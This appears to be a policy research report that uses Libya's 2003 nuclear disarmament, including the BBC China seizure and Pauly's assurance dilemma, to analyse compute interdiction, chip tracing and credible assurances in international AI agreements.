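
The seizure denied Libya some parts, gave its opponents proof, and cast doubt on whether more parts would come. Losing the parts probably mattered least. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, and many components had already arrived. Those the IAEA examined in January 2004 were still in unopened boxes.

Libya had received no rotating parts for these machines. The most important is the rotor, the tube that spins the gas, and the rest of the machine is useless without it. The components Libya had bought earlier for 200 older centrifuges also came without rotors or magnets. The IAEA's reports do not link the missing rotors to the seizure. Libya may have hoped to make some rotors itself, because it had a stock of suitable steel and had set up a precision machine shop to manufacture centrifuges, though the network had supplied that shop too.

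The containers mattered more as proof in the talks, but seizing them also put at risk everything Libya had yet to receive. Nearly all its nuclear technology came from abroad, and many legitimate suppliers had long refused to sell to it. Once the Khan network was exposed, Libya would have had to find another supplier for thousands of rotors.

Libya had lost supplies before. It made a deal with Khan in 1991, but the United Nations embargo of 1992 helped to prevent delivery, and much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. The IAEA later heard from Iranian scientists who had seen and received some of it. In 2004 Libya reported that other centrifuge parts it had ordered had never arrived. A State Department official quoted in Arms Control Today's *IAEA*, a news report from that summer, said that the suppliers might have cheated Libya, the goods might have been returned to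 the suppliers, or a third party might have the parts. Keeping equipment from one buyer can therefore leave it available to another.

### Could Libya have used the parts?

If Libya's programme was going to fail anyway, the seizure could not have denied it much. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) argues that authoritarian rulers tend to ruin their own nuclear projects by managing scientists through fear and greed. All seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and they took about 17 years. He writes that Libya bought everything in Khan's catalogue but could not make it work, and that inspectors found much of it still in its packing crates.

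Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, traces the Libyan program's dysfunction to Qaddafi's dismantling of most state institutions in the 1970s. Scientists often did not come to work. Staff left some equipment unopened because they feared that fluctuating voltage would break it. Sand clogged the research reactor's cooling pipes.

The packing crates are weaker evidence for Hymans's argument than they seem, because deliveries for the advanced centrifuges had begun only a year before Libya's announcement, and nobody could have completed the machines without rotors. The uranium conversion plant that Libya bought from Japan is stronger evidence. Its components began arriving in 1986 without assembly instructions, and Libya did not have it assembled until 1998.

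Pauly replies that Libya's purchases became more serious towards the end, and that the last big order covered installation and training as well as equipment. He concedes that Libya might never have worked out how to build a bomb. Both sides can be largely right, because a government whose own engineers could not assemble a plant would depend more on a supplier who promised to do it, and losing that supplier would hurt more. According to the Wilson Center essay, Saif and Matuq both put Libya five years from the nuclear weapons threshold in 2003. Leaders who believed that, even if wrongly, would have seen the seizure as a threat to their chances of getting a bomb.

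### How much compute a seizure can deny

AI chips come from an even narrower supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares it with the supply of goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their export controls. Each dual-use item on the group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The paper discusses nuclear goods in general, and applying its comparison to the BBC China is this report's inference from the history.

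These figures understate the difference, because Khan's network did not need established nuclear manufacturers and could commission parts from an ordinary engineering firm such as Scope. No such firm can make an advanced AI chip, so smugglers have to divert finished chips from lawful trade, which gives governments a chance to track them from the factory onwards.

The number of chips that a smuggler needs depends on the size of the training run. The earlier calculation for an unmonitored cluster assumed that an H100 ran at half its peak speed. At a slightly more cautious 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty requires

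10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chip-days. The table compares this with 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which, Belfield reports, governments were converging in 2024 for extra scrutiny. It assumes that chips work equally well in clusters of any size.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
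| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

At the 2025 price given earlier for 16 chips, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, in the same range as the value of the BBC China's cargo. A single shipment of that value could therefore support a run prohibited under MIRI's draft. But it would contribute very little to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require a developer to divert tens of thousands of chips.

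Small seizures would do little against the lower threshold. If customs officers took 100 chips from a smuggler who had 1,000, the run would last 32 days instead of 29. If they took half, it would last 58 days. To stretch it to a year, they would have to take more than 920. A shortage of rotors can idle thousands of centrifuges whose other parts have all arrived, whereas a cluster that is missing some chips can still run on the rest. Chip controls therefore need to catch most of the diverted supply, or keep the total small enough that what gets through does not matter.

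The CIA's dilemma would also be harder with chips. An agency that discovered a smuggling ring might want to watch it to find the hidden data centre. Libya's advanced centrifuge parts sat in boxes for a year while the agencies watched, but a competent developer could be using smuggled chips within weeks, and 1,000 chips could finish a prohibited run while investigators were still tracing them.

### Tracing chips and threatening future supply

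Investigators could learn little about a buyer's intentions from a seized chip, because it has many lawful uses, but the chip could help them trace how it left lawful trade. In the BBC China case, the name on the boxes helped police trace the parts to their manufacturer. Belfield proposes making such tracing routine, first with a unique identifier for each advanced chip and an international registry, then with records of every transfer and random audits. Features on the chip itself, such as location tracking, could follow.

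An auditor could then ask an owner to show a chip that the registry lists at a particular data centre. Belfield also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

The closest counterpart to the doubt about future supply is what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips, and a country that abandoned the rules would lose access to later generations. This would put continuous pressure on importers and would not depend on a lucky seizure. But the pressure would take effect more slowly than it did on Libya. Libya's unfinished centrifuges were worthless without further deliveries, while a developer that lost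 access to new chips could keep using its existing ones for years.

### Objections to relying on chips

Chips emit no radiation, as critics of the nuclear comparison often note, and this makes inspections harder. The IAEA could examine uranium particles on Libya's equipment, but a training run leaves no such residue. The lack of radiation matters less for interdiction, because the parts on the BBC China were ordinary machined metal and the agencies found them through informants, not detectors.

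The volume of lawful trade is a more serious problem. Centrifuges also have many industrial uses, but Libya's order for thousands of parts to enrich uranium was exceptional. A smuggler can hide a few thousand AI chips among the many that companies buy for ordinary business. Inspectors cannot open every crate, so they would depend on the registry, sellers who check their customers, and informants.

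A developer can also rent chips in another country's data centre, which leaves customs officers with no shipment to seize. The data centre's owner can still cut off the customer, so the host government has a means of control that it would lose if the chips were exported. Belfield's scheme therefore includes reports on large computing jobs for foreign customers. These reports would need to identify who was really paying, because a developer could divide its work among several providers or hide behind intermediaries.

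Better algorithms would weaken every limit based on chips. At the yearly rate of improvement cited earlier, in two years a thousand H100s could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about three days, and 16 could do it in under seven months. Belfield acknowledges that large gains in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would greatly weaken the case for these institutions.

Interdiction also cannot stop the transfer of files. Libya gave the IAEA two compact disks, one with a full set of drawings for the older centrifuge and instructions for assembling and testing it, and the other with similar data for the advanced model. Libya could do little with the drawings without the parts and the skill, but a buyer who already had suitable chips could start using stolen model weights at once.

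The pressure on Libya also depended on its position as a buyer. Other governments controlled the ports, the shipping company and the legitimate suppliers, and Libya had nothing comparable to withhold from them. No outside power could easily put the same pressure on the United States, whose companies design the leading AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, but China is building its own supply, and seizures and export bans threaten it less as its domestic chips improve. Libya also tried to reduce its dependence by buying the workshop for its centrifuge programme in 2001, but it had too few trained people to build an industry around it. China already has a large electronics industry and many engineers.

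## Why a party that gives up a capability may doubt the promises made to it

By late 2003 Qaddafi had good reason to believe American threats, but he was much less sure that giving up his weapons would keep the United States from carrying them out. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, Pauly calls this problem the assurance dilemma. An assurance is a credible promise not to punish or attack a party that complies. A state strong enough to make credible threats has trouble making such a promise, because nothing would stop it from attacking an opponent that had disarmed. On the podcast Trending Globally, Pauly says that American threats work only about a third of the time. A government that receives a threat considers whether it will suffer even if it complies, as well as whether it will suffer if it refuses.

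Verification cannot remove a disarming party's doubt about the promises made to it, because inspectors can report whether the other side is keeping those promises today but not whether it will keep them in later years.

### Greater threats and larger purchases

Pauly applies the dilemma to only part of Libya's quarrel with Washington. The United States wanted Qaddafi gone from 1986, when American aircraft bombed one of his homes, until 1998, and no assurance could have made that demand acceptable. Libyan officials later told Braut-Hegghammer that they had tried to offer to give up the nuclear programme before the UN imposed sanctions in 1992. The cool American response convinced them that they would get nothing for it.

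Libya's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a better test, because by then Washington had stopped demanding a new regime. Libya's foreign minister recalled a message, passed on by Algeria's president, that Bush would destroy Libya's weapons if Libya did not get rid of them. Qaddafi took the danger seriously enough that he asked Arab leaders to vouch for him and offered help against terrorists. Yet within months his government paid Khan for the plant with 10,000 centrifuges. Pauly concludes that Qaddafi wanted to keep his weapons programme because he did not trust the Americans to leave him alone without it.

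The purchase shows that a greater threat failed to stop the programme, but not that the threat made Libya buy more. Libya had already decided in 1995 to revive the programme and had received two advanced centrifuges in September 2000, so it might have placed the order anyway.

Libya's reaction to Saddam Hussein's capture on 13 December 2003 is more telling. Libya had already revealed the most secret parts of its programme to the visiting experts, and a deal was close. After the capture, it suggested postponing the announcement and asked for assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow Qaddafi. Qaddafi told Blair he feared an American attack if he admitted to having the weapons.

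### Was it fear, sanctions or reassurance?

Bush's vice president, Dick Cheney, often pointed out that Libya's announcement came within a week of Saddam's capture. The timing of the December visit rules out the capture as the cause, but the invasion of Iraq could still have mattered. According to Salama's *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?*, Qaddafi reportedly told Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi that he would do whatever the Americans wanted because he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid.

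Others credit sanctions and patient diplomacy. Martin Indyk, who led secret talks for the Clinton administration, wrote that Libya had offered to give up weapons in May 1999, four years before the invasion of Iraq. Salama says Libya offered its whole arsenal, but the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* mentions only chemical weapons. The Americans wanted to settle the Lockerbie bombing first. Libya also had economic reasons to make a deal. In 2003 it pumped half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed.

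Sanctions explain well why Libya wanted an agreement, and fear may explain why it wanted one in 2003. Neither explains why Libya approached MI6 in March and then admitted so little until the autumn, since the sanctions were old and the fear was already acute. Pauly's account explains the delay better. But he rates both the threat and the assurance as high by December 2003, so the case is not evidence that assurance would have worked without the threat, and he does not claim that it would have. The seized containers served as both pressure and reassurance, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

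### What reassured Libya

The United States and Britain began by separating their demands. In August 1998 they offered to end UN sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, while American sanctions stayed tied to the weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions at once. Libya could therefore see whether settling one dispute brought the promised relief before it risked anything on the next.

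They also kept out people who might have wrecked a deal. Bush gave the talks to the CIA and did not want even his secretaries of state and defence to know. John Bolton, whom the Libyans knew to be hostile, learned of the agreement only after Libya announced it. Israel was another worry because it could have launched its own air strikes on Libya. Before the first meeting, in a Geneva hotel, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the breakfast room where Kappes was waiting, and the British officer hurried to send the Libyans to another floor.

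The leaders' personal messages came last. Early in the talks the Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact and were told they must disarm before anyone would guarantee anything. They then asked to meet someone more senior than an intelligence officer, and Blair sent a senior diplomat with a letter promising a positive response. In November Kappes passed on Bush's "personal desire for friendship", and Blair telephoned Qaddafi after Saddam's capture.

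Pauly acknowledges having less direct evidence of how the Libyan government interpreted some of these signals, especially the exclusion of the hawks. The best evidence is Saif al-Islam's remark that the quiet handling of the seizure reassured his father.

### A simple calculation

Pauly offers no formula for the dilemma, but a simple one can illustrate it. Let *q* be the chance, as the disarming party sees it, that the other side will betray it. *B* is the reward if the promise holds, *L* the loss from betrayal, and *C* the cost of holding out. The party should give up its capability if

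(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* > −*C*,

or, rearranged, if *q* < (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *L*).

With *B* at 10, *C* at 20 and *L* at 100, the party should accept if it estimates the chance of betrayal at below 27 per cent. If betrayal would be ten times worse, with *L* at 1,000, the limit drops to 3 per cent.

A harsher threat raises *C*, which should make acceptance more likely. But it can also raise *q*, because it suggests that the other side wants a fight. In the first case, *q* is 20 per cent and the party accepts. Suppose a new threat doubles *C* to 40, which raises the limit on *q* to 45 per cent. If the same threat raises *q* to 50 per cent, the party refuses, even though refusing would do it twice as much harm as before. Qaddafi's hesitation after Saddam's capture fits this pattern.

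### The promise after 2003

Libya received much of its economic reward within a year. The United States lifted its travel ban in February 2004 and allowed most trade from 23 April. Bush ended the remaining sanctions under his emergency powers and released frozen assets on 20 September, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2004). Pauly dates the main relief to 23 April 2005, but he probably has the year wrong, since the White House statement and the Arms Control Association's chronology both contradict him. Libya stayed on the list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2006, when the United States also restored full diplomatic relations.

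Officials disagreed about what Washington had promised Libya. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lifts More Sanctions on Libya* quotes Flynt Leverett, a former official, who said Washington had offered to lift sanctions as "an explicit quid pro quo". A senior official had denied in December 2003 that there was any specific discussion of lifting them.

The security promises were even vaguer. Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center, says that by late 2004 the Libyans were frustrated because the security assurances and weapons they expected had not arrived. In 2009 Qaddafi, who had little else left to bargain with, held up a shipment of enriched uranium he had agreed to send abroad. His son Saif said disappointment with the rewards was a main reason.

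Britain gave Libya a written security assurance, but the United States never did. In a joint letter of 26 June 2006, Britain and Libya each promised not to threaten or use force against the other's territorial integrity or political independence. The letter's wording closely follows the UN Charter, which already bound both countries, so it added a political commitment more than a new legal one.

Libyans rose against Qaddafi in February 2011, and his forces moved to crush them. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. American, British and other NATO aircraft then helped the rebels overthrow him, and rebels killed him in October. Pauly counts this as a breach of both the British letter and the American assurance. The governments involved could answer that they had never promised to protect Qaddafi from the consequences of attacking his own people. That answer may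 be legally correct, but it would do little to reassure a ruler deciding whether to disarm.

Obama's advisers seem to have barely discussed the 2003 bargain when they debated intervening in Libya in 2011. Pauly compared the memoirs of six participants, including Obama. Robert Gates and Joe Biden argued against intervening, and Hillary Clinton and Susan Rice for it, but none of the senior advisers appears to have mentioned the bargain. Some younger staff members warned that Iran and others might decide they needed nuclear weapons as protection, and the conversation moved on. Burns, who was in the government in both 2003 and 2011, thought that Qaddafi had kept his side of the deal on weapons and terrorism.

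Bush and Blair may well have meant what they said, but by 2011 both had left office and their successors were worried about a massacre. Even a small yearly risk of this kind adds up. A promise with a 4 per cent chance of failing in any year has a 28 per cent chance of failing within eight years, which is above the 27 per cent limit in the first example.

### The "Libya model"

American officials began to recommend Libya's example within months of the announcement. They used "Libya model" to mean full disarmament first and rewards afterwards, although Libya received some of the rewards while it was still disarming. Since 2011, critics have used the phrase to mean disarmament followed by overthrow.

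North Korea took the second view as soon as the bombing started in 2011, and called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic". Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for loading his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handing it to the West. In 2018 Bolton, by then President Trump's national security adviser, proposed the Libya model for North Korea, whose deputy foreign minister rejected it. Trump tried to reassure North Korea by saying he had a different arrangement in mind, but also threatened that it could end up like Libya if it refused a deal.

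Defenders of the 2003 bargain reply that Qaddafi fell to a revolt and that his weapons programme could not have saved him. The second point is strong, because Libya was years from a bomb in 2003 and Salama, writing before the revolt, judged its whole arsenal an inadequate deterrent against established military powers. Keeping the programme would also have meant continued sanctions and the risk of an earlier attack. In the formula, a war that would have happened anyway should not count as a loss from disarming.

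This reply is a better defence of Qaddafi's decision than of the promise made to him. Other governments also want to know whether Western leaders will remember an assurance once it becomes inconvenient, and the record of 2011 is discouraging. A government with a more advanced programme than Libya's would also lose more by surrendering it.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The Libyan precedent came up again when the United States and Iran prepared for talks in April 2025. Eichner reports in *Netanyahu outlines Israel's demands for Iran nuclear deal ahead of US-Iran talks* that Israel's prime minister would accept only a "Libyan style" agreement, in which outsiders would blow up the installations. This was harsher than the original arrangement, since most of Libya's equipment had been removed by air and sea. According to the Atlantic Council, Senator Tom Cotton said that Trump also preferred a deal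 like Libya's. The New Arab's *Can the Libya model work for Iran's nuclear programme?* quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying the Americans must be "dreaming".

In Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), Pauly says the 2015 nuclear deal depended heavily on persuading Iran that the United States would really lift sanctions and refrain from bombing. Trump left the deal in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 they began a much larger war and killed Khamenei. Pauly thinks a surviving Iranian leader might now conclude that the country's mistake was not trying to get the bomb soon enough.

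The two governments have since exchanged written promises. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), both presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June that committed each side not to start a war or threaten force against the other. The United States agreed to end all sanctions, and Iran agreed to dispose of its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site. The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated.

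In the autumn, mediators were still looking for assurances that both sides could believe. *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (i24NEWS, 2026) relays a report that China and Russia would act as guarantors. Talks with Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough in early November. *Vice President Vance leads quiet push for new US-Iran deal* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Vance had proposed direct negotiations in a letter to the secretary of Iran's security council.

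### Three parties to an AI agreement

Pauly writes about nuclear coercion, so applying his dilemma to AI is an inference. A leading state would be betrayed if its rival kept developing AI in secret, or waited for a good moment and left the agreement. If the first country to build much more capable AI could turn it into a lasting military lead, the loss might be permanent. In that case, the second example, with its limit of 3 per cent, may be closer to how that state's government sees the bargain.

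That limit depends on what the government expects without an agreement. MIRI's researchers think that an unrestrained race would probably end in catastrophe, which makes *C* very large. With *B* at 10, *L* at 1,000 and *C* at 500, a party should accept up to a 50 per cent risk of betrayal. A government that thinks it can win the race safely would accept only about 3 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree on how well inspectors can detect cheating and still disagree on whether to sign.

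A weaker state that agrees to forgo the most capable AI is closer to Libya's position. It would depend on others for chips or for access to finished models, and its suppliers could cut these off during a quarrel over trade or human rights. A partial answer, suggested by the separation of demands in 1998, is to let suppliers cut off access only for breaches of the AI rules. The weaker state might also receive less than it expected. Castelli notes that Libya's past continued to hinder its requests for help with peaceful nuclear power.

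A company that stops while its rivals continue has no promise to rely on. In the formula, *q* is close to one, and the company should stop only if it would lose less by stopping than by continuing. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that pauses can keep its chips, staff and model weights, so its loss is more recoverable than a disarmed state's. But customers and researchers may leave, and its rivals' models still reach the public. A government rule that binds every competitor would change this calculation much more than a stronger pledge from one of them.

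### Threats of sabotage and force

Some proposals would enforce restraint through attacks on violators. MIRI's draft treaty allows sabotage and military action against dangerous AI development as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, using methods from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

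Such threats make holding out riskier, but they have the weakness that Pauly identifies. A state that complies must believe that it will be safe from attack, even if a rival misreads activity at its data centres or wants an excuse to strike. Inspections make that harder to believe if the rival can also use them to choose targets. An agreement could require the parties to agree that a violation had occurred before any of them used force, but this would give a real violator more time, perhaps enough to finish a prohibited training run.

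### Possible remedies and their price

The most familiar remedy is to proceed in stages, with each side giving up a little and checking that the other has done the same before continuing. Stages help because each kept promise is evidence about the next one, and because a betrayal halfway through does less damage than one at the end. Dividing a bargain into ten equal parts does not by itself change the limit on *q*, since *B*, *C* and *L* all shrink together. Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects four years before it gave up its weapons. AI developers may not have four years, and they would keep improving their models during the early stages.

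Shared benefits raise *B*. In the example with *L* at 1,000 and *C* at 20, raising *B* from 10 to 50 moves the limit only from 3 to about 7 per cent, so benefits alone will not persuade a party that fears ruin. They should work better with weaker states, which have less to fear and more to gain. How much sharing reduces safety depends on what the parties share. Access to a model that stays in a supervised data centre is fairly easy to withdraw, whereas chips and weights would help the recipient build dangerous systems later.

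Keeping the ability to resume reduces *L* directly. The 2015 deal let Iran keep some enrichment, and after Trump withdrew from the deal, Iran gradually rebuilt its centrifuge programme. But Iran's nearness to a weapon did not prevent the attacks of 2025 and 2026, and it gave the attackers a reason to attack. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats the regional war of 2023 to 2025 as a test of whether such a capability deters anyone.

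For AI, this remedy would mean keeping idle chips under seal and retaining the teams that know how to use them. A party that left the agreement with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month. Its rivals could do the same, which should discourage betrayal, but everyone would have only weeks of warning before the race resumed. Destroying the chips would give everyone more warning but would also make each party more afraid of being cheated.

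Libya negotiated with two governments that could hurt it badly and could also lift most of the sanctions against it. No third government has comparable power over the United States and China. Each would have to both threaten and reassure the other, with no stronger power to guarantee the agreement. Unlike Qaddafi in 2011, each would also keep the means to retaliate if the other broke its word.
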